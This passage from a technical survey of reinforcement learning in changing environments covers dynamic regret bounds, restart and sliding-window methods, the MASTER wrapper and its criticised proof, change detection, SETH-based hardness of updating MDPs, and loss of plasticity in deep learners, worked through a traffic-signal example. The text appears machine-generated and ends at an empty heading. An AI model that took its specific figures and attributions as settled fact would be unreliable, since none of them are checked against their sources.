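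| Drift with $D=100$ | 46,000 | 0.046 |

In the last row, the expected reward shifts by only 0.0001 per step on average, and the best $W$ is 464 steps. Over that time the drift adds up to about 0.046, which is also about the error that noise leaves in an estimate from 464 samples. A longer memory would reduce the error from noise, but the estimate would rely more on outdated rewards.

The two rates also show that some changes are too small to be worth responding to. If the 100 segments differed by only 0.001 each, $D$ would be about 0.1. Adding the 1,000 for a stationary problem to the drift formula would then give about 5,600, which is less than the 10,000 for relearning everything after each change.

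### Drift that never slows

Theorists look for regret that is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than $T$, so that the average loss per step approaches zero. Steady drift rules this out. If the environment moves by a fixed amount $c$ at every step, then $D=cT$ and

$$D^{1/3}T^{2/3}=(cT)^{1/3}T^{2/3}=c^{1/3}\,T$$

The regret is now linear. With $c=0.0001$, the learner loses about 0.046 per step over the first million steps and the same over the next ten million. By the time it has gathered enough data to correct an error, the environment has changed again. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) concludes that under gradual continuous change, regret can be sublinear only if the change dies away quickly enough, so that the environment approaches a stationary one.

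Abrupt changes at a constant rate have the same effect. With one change every 10,000 steps, $L=T/10{,}000$ and $\sqrt{LT}=T/100$, a loss of 0.01 per step for as long as the system runs. The theorems avoid this loss by assuming that the segments grow longer as $T$ increases, but changes such as rush hours at a traffic signal do not become rarer over time.

A controller with linear regret can still be useful, since losing 1% of the reward forever may be an excellent result. But a proof of sublinear regret has little bearing on a system whose surroundings keep changing at the same pace. The size of the constant matters more, and most published rates omit it.

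### How the size of the problem enters

A controller with many states has much more to relearn than a bandit. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Non-Stationary RL*, proved the first lower bound for changing MDPs, which no algorithm can beat in the worst case. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and episodes of $H$ steps, it is

$$S^{1/3}A^{1/3}D^{1/3}H^{2/3}T^{2/3}$$

up to a constant. Their $D$ adds up the largest changes in the rewards and in the dynamics. Their algorithm, RestartQ-UCB, comes within a factor of $H^{1/3}$ of this, ignoring logarithms.

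The guarantee is informative only when it is smaller than $T$, the most reward the learner could lose. For RestartQ-UCB, that requires roughly $T>SADH^3$. If we divide the operation of the junction, which has 324 states and 11 actions, into episodes of ten decisions and set $D=100$, the guarantee becomes informative after about 356 million decisions, or 508 years. By the same rough calculation, a method that matched the lower bound exactly would still need 51 years.

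*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) gives the matching lower bound for $N$ abrupt changes, $\sqrt{SAH^3NT}$, where $T$ now counts episodes. With 100 changes, this bound also works out to 51 years for the junction.

These figures describe the hardest environment with 324 states, not a typical one. At a real junction, learning about a medium queue in one lane also gives a controller some information about a high queue in the same lane, and a designer can exploit such regularities. The proof in *DARLING* constructs the worst case by dividing time into stationary segments and giving each segment its own hard-to-find best action, so that nothing learned in one segment helps in the next. A morning rush hour that resembles yesterday's is a much easier problem, so the bounds do not rule out methods that store policies for contexts that return.

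### Forgetting on a schedule

The oldest way to turn these calculations into an algorithm is to restart. UCRL2, which Jaksch, Ortner and Auer published in 2010, counts how often each action in each state has led to each next state. From these counts it calculates a range of dynamics that fit the data, then follows the policy that would be best under the most favourable dynamics in that range. Rarely tried actions have wide ranges, so they look promising and the learner tries them. After the environment changes, however, thousands of old counts produce a narrow range around the old dynamics. To handle up to a known number of changes, Jaksch and colleagues clear the counts at planned times and start again.

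A sliding window discards old data more gradually than restarts do. In 2018, Gajane, Ortner and Auer proposed estimating the dynamics from only the most recent observations, with each new observation replacing the oldest. Other methods discount old data by a constant factor, much as a constant step size does in Q-learning. All of these methods require choosing a restart interval, window length or discount factor, and the best choice depends on how much the environment will change.

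A window can still contain data from two contexts. Mao and colleagues recount an example by Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu in which a learner using such mixed data wrongly estimates that a move between two states is very unlikely. The learner may then plan to avoid a move that is actually easy. Cheung and colleagues counter this by widening the range of dynamics that the learner treats as possible.

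Fixed schedules also waste data when changes are abrupt and rare. According to Wei and Luo, methods with a fixed restart interval, window or discount factor achieve at best $L^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, even if the designer knows $L$. With a million steps and 100 segments, that is a loss of 0.046 per step instead of 0.01. A schedule tuned for this case restarts about 2,150 times for 99 changes, because the designer does not know when they will come.

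RestartQ-UCB has the same weakness in practice. At each restart it resets every action value to the highest possible total reward, so that every action looks worth trying again. Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, found a significant gap between its near-optimal guarantee and its measured performance, and tried three remedies. A partial restart raises each value only as far as it could have risen under the variation budget. An adaptive restart happens when the rewards suggest that relearning would help. A selective restart combines both ideas but changes only some of the values. At best, these remedies cut dynamic regret by 74% in randomly generated MDPs and by 91% in a maze-like test that is hard to explore.

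To decide whether to restart, the adaptive rule compares the reward in the latest window of episodes with the reward in the window when the controller was first learning and with the best window so far. If these are 60, 20 and 100, and $n$ windows remain, continuing should yield $60n$, while restarting should yield 20 in the first window and 100 in each of the other $n-1$. Restarting is therefore better if more than two windows remain. This calculation assumes that the controller can get back to 100. If a road closure has made long queues unavoidable, the rule can call for a restart even though the current policy is still the best one available. The rule also requires knowing when the task will end, and the partial and selective versions require the variation budget.

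### MASTER: adapting without advance knowledge

Engineers rarely know how much their environment will change, so a method that works without this information would be valuable. Researchers had such methods for some bandit problems by 2019. In 2021, Wei and Luo presented MASTER, a wrapper that adapts algorithms designed for stationary environments to changing ones. They reported a proof that MASTER achieves the smaller of the two optimal rates in bandits and episodic MDPs without knowing $L$ or $D$.

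MASTER works in blocks, and in each block it randomly schedules many copies of the learning algorithm with different lifespans. Whenever several copies overlap, it follows the one with the shortest lifespan and pauses the rest. Short-lived copies start fresh and can reveal large changes quickly, while long-lived copies can reveal small ones. Every copy also produces an optimistic estimate of the best achievable reward, and MASTER uses these estimates in two tests:

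1. When a copy finishes, has it earned clearly more than the lowest optimistic estimate in the block? If so, the environment has probably improved.
2. Have the rewards since the start of the block fallen clearly short of the estimates? If so, the current policy has probably gone out of date.

If either test finds a change, MASTER discards everything and begins a new block.

To keep false alarms rare, the first test requires a gap of at least $54(\log_2 T+1)\ln(T/\delta)/\sqrt{T}$, where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of error. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the gap can never exceed 1. Gerogiannis and colleagues proved that, even under the most favourable assumptions, $T$ must be at least 1.24 billion steps before the detection mechanism can work as designed. At one decision a second, that is about 39 years. The second test's threshold is a third as high, so by the same arithmetic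 it could conceivably sound an alarm from about 80 million steps, or two and a half years. Both figures are best cases. With the settings that Wei and Luo propose for bandits, a problem with just two options needs at least 143 billion steps.

The regret guarantee becomes useful even later. The optimal rate for a bandit with no changes is about $\sqrt T$, but MASTER's bound multiplies this by large constants and several logarithms. Theorists' notation omits these factors, so MASTER's rate was optimal in that notation. For a million steps, the full bound on loss is about 1.4 billion, although no learner could lose more than a million. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that the bound stays above this trivial limit until $T$ reaches $4\times10^{14}$, or nearly 13 million years at one decision a second.

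The figures are larger still for reinforcement learning with more than one state. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that MASTER's detection needs at least $1.442\times10^{19}$ episodes in MDPs with a finite table of states. They also report an error in the proof of its regret bound. At the start of a block, MASTER randomly chooses which copies to schedule. One step of the proof considers only moments when the block is still running, but uses the original probabilities for those choices. Those probabilities no longer apply, because the scheduled copies can trigger a restart, so whether the block is still running depends partly on which copies were chosen. Gerogiannis and colleagues know of no way to repair the argument, and without it the regret bound has no valid proof.

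This criticism comes from a group that develops competing methods, but the threshold argument is easy to check because it needs only the formula and the fact that no reward exceeds 1. The error in the proof is more technical, and another proof might still establish the same rate. Wei and Luo themselves also describe a flaw in several earlier papers on linear bandits, where each option's reward is a weighted sum of its known features. Correcting that flaw weakened the guarantees from $D^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ to $D^{1/4}T^{3/4}$. In the million-step example, this raises the loss from 0.046 to 0.1 per step.

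Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025) build on MASTER's framework in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*. They study transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, that adapt by reading a record of recent actions and rewards without changing their parameters. They derive the same two rates under assumptions taken from Wei and Luo, so any flaw in the original analysis may carry over. Their bound also contains a term for imperfect training, which grows with $T^2$ and shrinks with the square root of the number of training runs. Keeping that term below $\sqrt T$ for a task of only 1,000 steps would take at least a billion training runs. In their experiments, the transformers matched or outperformed expert algorithms without such a guarantee.

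### Quickest change detection

MASTER looks for change indirectly, by checking whether a learner is breaking its own regret guarantee. Quickest change detection, a branch of statistics, tests the observations directly. Its aim is to raise an alarm as soon as possible after a change while keeping false alarms below a set rate. The running total described earlier is a detector of this kind, but it needed to know the odds in both contexts. A generalised likelihood ratio test does not. It considers every point at which the record could divide into "before" and "after", and measures how much better two separate averages explain the data than one overall average:

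$$G_k=k\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{1:k},\hat\mu_{1:n})+(n-k)\,\mathrm{kl}(\hat\mu_{k+1:n},\hat\mu_{1:n})$$

Here $n$ is the number of observations, $k$ is the candidate changepoint, each $\hat\mu$ is the average of the observations in its subscript, and kl measures how different two probabilities are. The detector reports a change when any $G_k$ exceeds a threshold that grows slowly with $n$.

Detection is slower when less is known about the change. In the earlier example of the 40-second green, suppose the controller has 100 noon observations and uses a threshold designed for a run of 50,000 steps. If the outcomes match the odds exactly, the alarm sounds after about 66 rush-hour observations. The earlier detector needed about eight, partly because it was designed for that specific change and partly because its threshold allowed more false alarms. If only one decision in ten gives a relevant observation,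 collecting 66 takes more than eight hours, which is longer than the rush hour lasts.

Gerogiannis and colleagues compared the two approaches in bandits with five options and 100,000 steps, averaging over 4,000 runs. In one version, each change moved the average rewards of randomly chosen options by between 0.1 and 0.4. In a harder version, the worst option became the best by a margin of 0.005 to 0.05. The table gives the average number of alarms when the changes were evenly spaced. The detector is a likelihood ratio test, used with a standard bandit algorithm and occasional forced exploration.

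| Actual changes | 3,163 | 1,000 | 317 | 101 | 32 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MASTER, either version | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detector, larger changes | 98 | 137 | 120 | 69 | 27 | 8 |
| Detector, small changes | 148 | 84 | 51 | 22 | 7 | 1 |

MASTER never raised an alarm, as the theory predicted. Its regret was close to that of a bandit algorithm that restarted at random with a 5% chance at every step. The methods with detectors had lower regret throughout, and in most cases they outperformed random restarts tuned with knowledge of how often changes occurred. But with 1,000 changes they raised an alarm for at most about one in seven, and when changes were both rare and small they missed nearly all of them.

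Versions without forced exploration did better still on the larger changes. This is surprising, because a learner that ignores an option cannot see it improve. *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) shows that this problem remains even when rewards contain no noise. One look at an option then reveals its exact value, but the learner must keep looking in case the value rises. In the simulations of Gerogiannis and colleagues, a change often affected several options at once, so the learner could probably detect many changes from the options it was already using.

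The same group has since developed DARLING, a general method based on change detection. It runs an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm but occasionally chooses actions at random for an episode. It uses the data from these episodes only to test for changes in the rewards and dynamics, and it restarts the learner when it detects one. Under certain conditions, its regret matches the lower bound for abrupt changes in finite MDPs. Gerogiannis and colleagues tested it on ten simulated benchmarks over 50,000 episodes, with up to 659 changes on average. It collected more reward than every competing method, including MASTER, and also did well under drift.

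The theorem's conditions are demanding. Random actions must reach every state often enough, and changes must be far enough apart for the detector to collect samples before and after each one. At the junction, with ten-decision episodes and a 50,000-episode run, DARLING's formula would at first schedule one test episode in every 278. A given action in a given state at a given step would then come up about once in 14 years. The DARLING paper says that its experiments break the conditions in almost all cases. The good results are therefore evidence that the method works on small simulated problems, but the theorem does not guarantee them.

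*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for bandits. Its method, DAL, outperformed its competitors in nine types of bandit problem and on nine benchmarks built from real records, including stock prices, clinical trials and clicks on news stories. The guarantee again requires detectable, well-separated changes. In the linear test problems, the theoretical schedule for forced exploration would at first repeat only about every 165,000 steps, over three times the length of the experiment. The tested version also uses the learner's ordinary choices to check for changes, and these seem to account for most of its detections.

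Gerogiannis and colleagues tested DAL under drift by letting the hidden parameters wander randomly. They compared it with a method that gives recent data more weight and was given the true amount of variation. At the slowest drift, the weighted method had 7.3 times DAL's regret in one type of problem and 3.4 times in another. As the drift became faster, the weighted method overtook DAL in two of the three types. When drift is slow, the environment stays nearly stationary for long enough that an occasional restart suffices. Under fast drift, the data go out of date before a detector has enough evidence to justify a restart, so it is better to discount old data continuously.

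### Using worst-case results in practice

For an engineer, this theory implies that memory should be shorter when the environment changes faster, and the formula for $W$ gives a first guess at its length. If changes are abrupt and rare, detecting them is better in principle than restarting on a schedule. If a change could improve an option that the controller no longer uses, the controller must still test that option sometimes. The lower bounds also show that no learner can track every environment without loss.

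The inputs to the formulas are harder to obtain. Traffic detectors don't measure $D$ directly, and past records show it only for contexts that have already occurred. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* extends the variation budget to continuous physical systems by assuming the dynamics are smooth in a specific mathematical sense. It measures the budget in terms of that smoothness, so an engineer would have to express bearing wear or a change in load as an abstract distance between functions.

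Because dynamic regret is a total over the whole period, a good guarantee on it can also hide poor performance over a short interval (Wang, Zhao and Zhou, 2026, *On the Relation Between Interval Regret and Dynamic Regret*). In the example with 100 segments, a regret of 10,000 over a million steps could mean a barely noticeable loss of 0.01 at every decision, but it could just as well mean 10,000 consecutive decisions that earn nothing when a perfect controller would have earned the maximum. At a junction where the controller makes a decision every 45 seconds, the second case would mean more than five days of gridlock.

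## What changing dynamics cost in computation and memory

Even a controller that had an exact model of how its environment had changed would have to compute and store a new policy. This takes very little computation or memory for one traffic signal. Larger problems are hard to solve even in a stationary environment, because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe each state.

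### How fast the tables grow

The junction described earlier has 324 states. If one controller ran two such junctions together, any state of the first could occur with any state of the second, giving 324² = 104,976 combined states. Three junctions would have 34 million, and a grid of 16 would have about 10⁴⁰. The number of actions multiplies too, from 11 green times at one junction to 121 pairs of green times at two. Finer measurements also add states. With ten queue levels per lane instead of three, a single junction has 40,000 states.

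The memory required depends on what the controller stores. Q-learning keeps one value for each action in each state, or $SA$ numbers for $S$ states and $A$ actions. A method that also models the dynamics needs the probability of every possible next state, or $S^2A$ numbers:

| Problem | States | Actions | Value table | Full transition model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One junction | 324 | 11 | 3,564 | 1.2 million |
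| A mid-sized problem | 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 1 billion |
| Two junctions together | 104,976 | 121 | 12.7 million | 1.3 trillion |

At eight bytes per number, the mid-sized problem needs 0.8 megabytes for its values and 8 gigabytes for its model. The model can be much smaller if most transitions are impossible. If each action leads to at most 20 next states, the model needs only 2 million probabilities.

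Storing values or a full model for every context multiplies these figures by the number of contexts. With 20 contexts, the mid-sized problem needs 16 megabytes for values or 160 gigabytes for full models. Padakandla describes RLCD, which stores full models, as highly memory intensive. RLCD also scores every stored model at every step, so its computation also grows with the number of contexts.

A factor of 20 is small compared with the growth of the state space, but the number of contexts can also grow exponentially. If traffic at each of 16 junctions can be heavy or light independently of the others, the grid has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 contexts. Keeping a separate table for each context is practical only when the environment as a whole has a few recurring patterns.

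### Two planning methods that did not scale

In a hidden-mode MDP, the controller cannot observe which of a few stationary modes is active, so it must plan with the probability of each. Suppose it assigns equal probability to noon and rush-hour traffic, and a 40-second green then fails to clear a high queue. With the odds from the earlier example, the probability of rush hour rises to 70%. The best action can depend on this probability as well as on the queues.

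With the probabilities rounded to whole percentages, two modes allow 101 beliefs, which turns the junction's 324 states into 32,724 combinations of state and belief. Five modes allow 4.6 million beliefs and 1.5 billion combinations. The solution method that Padakandla reviews also requires the dynamics of every mode to be known in advance. Padakandla judged the method too computationally intensive to use in practice, but thought that deep reinforcement learning could make it more feasible.

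Risk-averse tree search (RATS) avoids storing a table for every state. It assumes that the environment changes slowly and that the controller has an accurate snapshot of the current dynamics. From the current state, it searches a tree of possible actions and outcomes, and chooses an action on the assumption that the environment will change in the worst possible way. The tree grows quickly with each decision. If each of the junction's 11 actions can lead to 20 next states, there are 220 branches per decision. Looking three decisions ahead produces 10.6 million sequences, and looking five ahead produces 515 billion, even though five 45-second green lights cover less than four minutes of traffic. Padakandla concludes that RATS cannot scale to larger problems because of this planning step.

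### What deep networks relieved

A deep neural network replaces the table with a formula whose size need not grow with the number of states. A network for the 16-junction grid could take the queues and phases as inputs, pass them through two hidden layers of 64 units, and output a score for each green time at each junction. It would have about 24,000 parameters, while a table would need at least 10⁴⁰ entries. Twenty copies, one for each context, would take up about 4 megabytes. If a network of this size can control the system well, memory is a weak reason to assume a stationary environment.

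The saving comes from sharing parameters between states, so the network cannot store an arbitrary value for each one. This sharing also allows the overwriting that Hamadanian and colleagues observed when one network served several workloads.

### The work caused by one small change

Padakandla listed computation as a practical obstacle. Papadimitriou and Peng (2023) looked for a mathematical reason for this in *The complexity of non-stationary reinforcement learning*, asking how much computation it takes to update the solution of an MDP after a very small change. Their algorithm has access to the whole MDP and is notified of each change, so their measure excludes the additional work of gathering samples.

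Each change moves some probability from one next state to another, for one action in one state at one step of an episode. The algorithm only has to maintain an estimate of the highest total reward achievable from the starting state. Papadimitriou and Peng do not require a complete new policy after each change, because a single change can alter the best action in almost every state.

They proved that, for large problems with $H$ steps per episode, this takes time almost proportional to

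$$S\times A\times H$$

per change, on average over a worst-case sequence of changes, unless the strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) is false. With 10,000 states, 10 actions and 100 steps, the product is 10 million. The theorem describes how the work grows and does not predict a running time, but it implies that one altered entry can require almost as much work as going through all 10 million. In the hard cases they construct, each action leads to relatively few next states, so solving the problem from scratch takes about as long. Updating the old solution then has no large advantage over starting again.

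This matters more for larger problems. Recalculating the values for one junction over ten decisions, with a full transition model, takes about 11.5 million multiplications, or about a hundredth of a second on a computer that performs a billion per second. Two junctions controlled together would need 13 trillion multiplications, or 3.7 hours on the same computer.

The theorem also assumes that the answer must be updated after every few changes. If the start of rush hour alters thousands of entries at once, one recalculation covers them all. The result dates from 2023, so it cannot explain why designers assumed stationary environments in earlier years.

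### From comparing sets to updating an MDP

SETH concerns $k$-SAT, the problem of deciding whether $n$ true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most $k$ of the variables. Exhaustive search tries up to $2^n$ combinations. Under SETH, no algorithm is substantially faster for every $k$. More precisely, for every $\varepsilon>0$ there is some $k$ for which $k$-SAT cannot be solved in time $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$.

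Papadimitriou and Peng connect SETH to MDPs through the maximum inner product problem, which Abboud, Rubinstein and Williams had linked to SETH in 2017. Given two collections of $n$ sets, $B_1,\dots,B_n$ and $C_1,\dots,C_n$, drawn from a small pool of elements, the problem is to tell whether some $C$ set lies entirely inside some $B$ set or every $C$ set has only a tiny overlap with every $B$ set. Checking all pairs takes about $n^2$ comparisons, and if SETH is true, no algorithm can reduce this to, say, $n^{1.9}$.

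A simplified version of the construction turns these comparisons into updates of an MDP:

1. The controller chooses a $B$ set and moves to a random element of it.
2. If that element belongs to the current $C$ set, the controller receives a reward. The best policy therefore chooses the $B$ set with the largest overlap, and the value of that policy reveals the size of the overlap.
3. A few changes to the dynamics replace the current $C$ set with the next one. The number of changes is at most twice the number of elements in the pool.
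4. After all $n$ of the $C$ sets have had a turn, the recorded values show whether any of them lies inside a $B$ set.

The whole process needs only slightly more than $n$ changes. If the algorithm could handle each change in time $n^{0.9}$, it would finish all the comparisons in about $n^{1.9}$, which is impossible if SETH holds. So each change must take time close to $n$ on average, where $n$ is roughly the number of states. Papadimitriou and Peng then spread the $B$ sets over different actions and steps, which raises the bound to nearly $SAH$.

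The bound still applies if moderate errors are allowed. Suppose each $B$ set has 1,000 elements and each $C$ set has 100. If a $B$ set contains an entire $C$ set, a random element of $B$ has a 10% chance of earning the reward. The full construction gives the controller ten attempts, which raises the chance of success to $1-0.9^{10}$, or 65%. Success is worth $H/2$, so the best policy earns about $0.33H$. If no overlap exceeds two elements, ten attempts succeed only 2% of the time and the best policy earns just under $0.01H$, so even a rough estimate of the best policy's reward can distinguish the two cases.

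### Adding an action is cheaper

Papadimitriou and Peng also found that a changing MDP is much easier to handle if it changes only by gaining new actions. An algorithm can then keep its estimate within $\varepsilon$ of the best value in time of about $H^5/\varepsilon^3$ per addition, ignoring constants and logarithms. The number of states affects this time only through the logarithms.

This works because adding an action can never make the best policy worse, so values only rise. The algorithm passes on a change in a state's value only when the change exceeds $\varepsilon/4H$. Since no value can exceed $H$, it passes on at most $4H^2/\varepsilon$ changes per state. For each new action, the algorithm draws about $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ sample outcomes and revises the action's value only when a change is passed on from one of the sampled states. Multiplying the two figures gives the bound. If existing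 actions can change, values can rise and fall repeatedly, so this limit on revisions no longer holds.

A signal controller could gain an action if engineers allowed a 75-second green light. The efficient method would not help at a single junction, because with ten decisions per episode and an error of 1, the formula gives 100,000, while $SAH$ is only 35,640. The method becomes useful when the number of states is very large and the horizon is short, but it gives only an approximation. Papadimitriou and Peng proved that keeping the error down to about $1/T$ over $T$ additions takes time close to $T$ per addition, again unless SETH is false.

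They suggest that practical methods could explore further after each change and restart from scratch once exploration stops helping. Their lower bound does not cover controllers that use function approximation, such as deep networks, but they conjecture that a similar result holds for these.

### After the refutation of SETH

In October 2026, algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted SETH. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give their running time for any fixed $k$ as

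$$2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$$

The exponent grows more slowly than $n$, so for every $k$ the algorithms beat $2^{(1-\varepsilon)n}$ on large enough inputs, but those inputs are far too large for any computer. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

Papadimitriou and Peng's lower bound holds "unless SETH is false", so it no longer rules anything out now that SETH has been refuted. The refutation does not provide a fast way to update an MDP, because the reduction shows only that fast updates would lead to a fast algorithm for $k$-SAT, not the converse. The reduction also still shows that fast updates would solve the set comparison problem quickly, but the original reason for thinking that set comparison is hard is gone.

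The orthogonal vectors conjecture could provide another. The problem is to decide whether, among $n$ lists of $c \log n$ zeros and ones, some two never have a one in the same position. The conjecture is that, for any fixed $\varepsilon>0$, no algorithm solves this in time $n^{2-\varepsilon}$ for every constant $c$. SETH implies the conjecture but not the reverse, so the conjecture can hold even if SETH is false. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) reported in November that the conjecture was still open and that the new algorithms were not known to speed up the problem. Some lower bounds already depend on it directly, including those for data structures in *The Power of Bidegeneracy for Hypergraph Data Structures* (2026).

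Chen and Williams (2018), in *An Equivalence Class for Orthogonal Vectors*, proved that finding orthogonal vectors is equivalent to approximating the maximum inner product within a constant factor, such as 100. Either both problems have an algorithm substantially faster than $n^2$ or neither does. This equivalence could plausibly give the MDP bound a new basis, because Papadimitriou and Peng's argument needs a gap of only about 50 between its two cases. However, their argument starts from a more restrictive problem, in which the sets in each collection have equal sizes and one case involves complete containment. The new basis would require a proof that the equivalence carries over to this problem, and no one seems to have published one yet.

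Even then, the bound would depend on an unproved conjecture. Chukhin notes that the standard conjecture about 3SUM, which asks whether three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero, was also refuted in October 2026. The lack of a refutation is now weaker evidence for a conjecture than it was before that month. Chukhin proved a version of the orthogonal vectors conjecture for circuits with a fixed number of layers and somewhat longer vectors, but ordinary programs are not limited in this way.

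### Changes chosen by an adversary

A separate hardness result concerns learning. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2013) studies an adversary that chooses the whole sequence of dynamics and losses in advance. After each action, the learner sees the dynamics and losses that applied at that step. The learner's regret is measured against the best fixed policy, a less demanding standard than dynamic regret.

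They show that limited data do not prevent a learner from doing well in this setting. Their algorithm gives every policy a weight, lowers the weights of policies that would have done badly, and chooses among policies according to their weights. If losses lie between 0 and 1, its expected regret against any policy in a set $\Pi$ is at most

$$(4+2\tau^2)\sqrt{T\ln|\Pi|}+\ln|\Pi|$$

where $\tau$ measures how slowly the environment forgets its earlier state. The junction has $11^{324}$ policies that assign one green time to each state, or about 10³³⁷, but the logarithm of this number is only 777. With $\tau=1$ and a million steps, the guarantee limits the expected regret to about 0.17 per step. The obstacle is computational, since no computer could keep 10³³⁷ weights.

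Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues then give evidence that no efficient algorithm can replace this one in general. In a simple MDP they consider, the learner must find a path with low total loss through a network that changes every episode. If the adversary controls both the connections and their losses, learning efficiently is at least as hard as learning parity with noise. Each example in that problem is a string of bits, labeled by whether a secret subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. Ordinary algebra can find the subset quickly if every label is correct, but when some are wrong, the best algorithm they knew of takes time $2^{O(n/\log n)}$ for $n$ bits.

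In the reduction, the network has two parallel tracks, and the track the traveller is on shows whether the count so far is odd or even. The bits determine where the traveller can switch tracks, and the final connection adds a penalty if the prediction is wrong. An algorithm that learns efficiently in changing networks would therefore also learn noisy parities efficiently.

The assumption behind this result still seems to stand. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026), from August, relies on the assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn parities with random errors, whereas the reduction above allows errors chosen by an adversary. For random errors and uniformly random bit strings, *Verifiable quantum advantage in extremely low depth* (2026) describes known methods that take subexponential time, still much slower than polynomial. Both papers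 predate the refutation of SETH, but the new $k$-SAT algorithms are also far too slow to give a polynomial-time method for learning parities.

The result depends on the adversary controlling both the connections and the costs. Efficient algorithms exist when the connections are random and only the costs are adversarial, or when the connections are adversarial and the costs are drawn from a fixed distribution. Even when the adversary controls both, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give an efficient algorithm if the adversary must choose from a small set of networks. The regret is then proportional to the number of networks times $\sqrt T$. Over a million episodes, and ignoring other factors, the regret is 3,000 for three recurring patterns, such as morning, midday and evening traffic. For the 65,536 contexts of the 16-junction grid, it is 66 million. That guarantee is worthless if an episode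 can cost at most 1, because the regret then can't exceed a million.

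## Experiments on neural-network learners in changing simulators

A deep network can represent policies too large for a table, and its designer can let it adapt after deployment by leaving the learning algorithm on. Sometimes the network then performs worse than if it had stopped learning. Störck, Hartmann and colleagues (2026), in *Space-Sampled Value Decay*, simulated a spacecraft that had to land on one of two pads, with the correct pad switching about eight times in a million steps. A standard deep learner that trained throughout averaged a score of −281, while the same algorithm averaged −111 when it stopped learning after the first 200,000 steps. In the other five tests, the learner that kept training beat the one that stopped, but in all six some other method beat both.

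### How continued training goes wrong

One danger is catastrophic forgetting, a network's loss of earlier skills when it trains on new data. Because all states share the same weights, a correction for rush-hour traffic also shifts the values for noon. Without new noon data to correct those values, the network gradually loses its noon policy, much as Hamadanian and colleagues' single network lost its ability to handle earlier workloads.

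A network can also lose its plasticity, meaning its ability to learn anything new. Its units usually add up their weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. A unit that outputs $\max(0,\,x-3)$ for a single input $x$ between 0 and 1 always outputs zero, and would still do so if its weight were slightly different. Training adjusts each weight according to how much a small change would reduce the error, so it never again adjusts the incoming weight of this unit, which is called dead. Plasticity also declines when units become near-copies of one another or when weights grow so large that learning slows.

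The third problem is outdated training data. Many deep learners draw random samples from a replay buffer, a store of past actions and their results. After the dynamics change, much of the buffer describes an environment that no longer exists. If it holds the last million steps and the learner samples them evenly, nine samples in ten are still out of date 100,000 steps after the change. At the junction described earlier, with a decision every 45 seconds, replacing the whole buffer would take 17 months.

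The remedies conflict. A larger buffer slows forgetting but keeps outdated data for longer. Resetting the whole network restores its plasticity but erases its skills. The learner then needs a large buffer to relearn them, but if the dynamics have just changed, that buffer is full of misleading examples.

### A simulated ant on changing ground

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, trained a simulated ant-like robot with eight joints to walk forwards. Every 2 million steps, they changed the friction between its feet and the floor to a random value between 0.02 and 2.00. The learner used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that trains on recent experience and then discards it. The results are averages over 100 runs.

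Standard PPO performed well until the first change, then kept getting worse. Part of the cause was Adam, the routine that sets the size of each weight update. Adam divides a running average of recent gradients, which give the direction and strength of each update, by the square root of a running average of their squares. With the usual settings, the first average covers roughly the last 10 updates and the second the last 1,000. A sudden large gradient therefore raises the first average much faster than the second, and the weights change too much. Making both averages cover the same number of updates helped considerably, but performance still declined after the first two changes.

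Dohare and colleagues then held the friction constant for 50 million steps. Standard PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million the ant was failing in every episode. Studies of such tasks typically stop at 3 million steps, so they would miss the collapse. It combines two of the problems above, because the network forgot a good way of walking and could not learn another. Changing friction therefore cannot fully explain the first result, since over a long enough run, the data shifts caused by the learner's own changing policy were enough to ruin the controller.

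The remedy that worked best was continual backpropagation, which resets a few little-used units while ordinary training goes on. It scores each unit by a running average of its influence on the next layer:

$$u\leftarrow 0.99\,u+0.01\,|h|\sum_k |w_k|$$

Here $h$ is the unit's output and the $w_k$ are its outgoing weights. From time to time, the algorithm picks the unit with the lowest score, gives it new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero so that the reset does not disturb what the network currently does. A new unit starts with a score of zero, so the algorithm protects it from another reset until it has had time to become useful. In the ant's network, with 256 units per layer and a replacement rate of 0.0001, the algorithm resets about one unit per layer every 39 updates.

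PPO with continual backpropagation and a weak penalty on large weights lost little or no plasticity as the friction changed. With constant friction, it kept improving for all 50 million steps. A penalty alone also kept the ant's performance from collapsing, but only when it was ten times as strong, and then the ant's walking stayed mediocre. On another simulated robot, the penalty alone did not fully prevent the decline.

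Continual backpropagation does not address forgetting. It scores each unit only on its usefulness for current data, so a unit that matters on slippery ground may score low on dry ground and be replaced. Results in reinforcement learning were also sensitive to the replacement rate, which an engineer would have to choose before knowing how the environment will change.

### Returning to old Atari games

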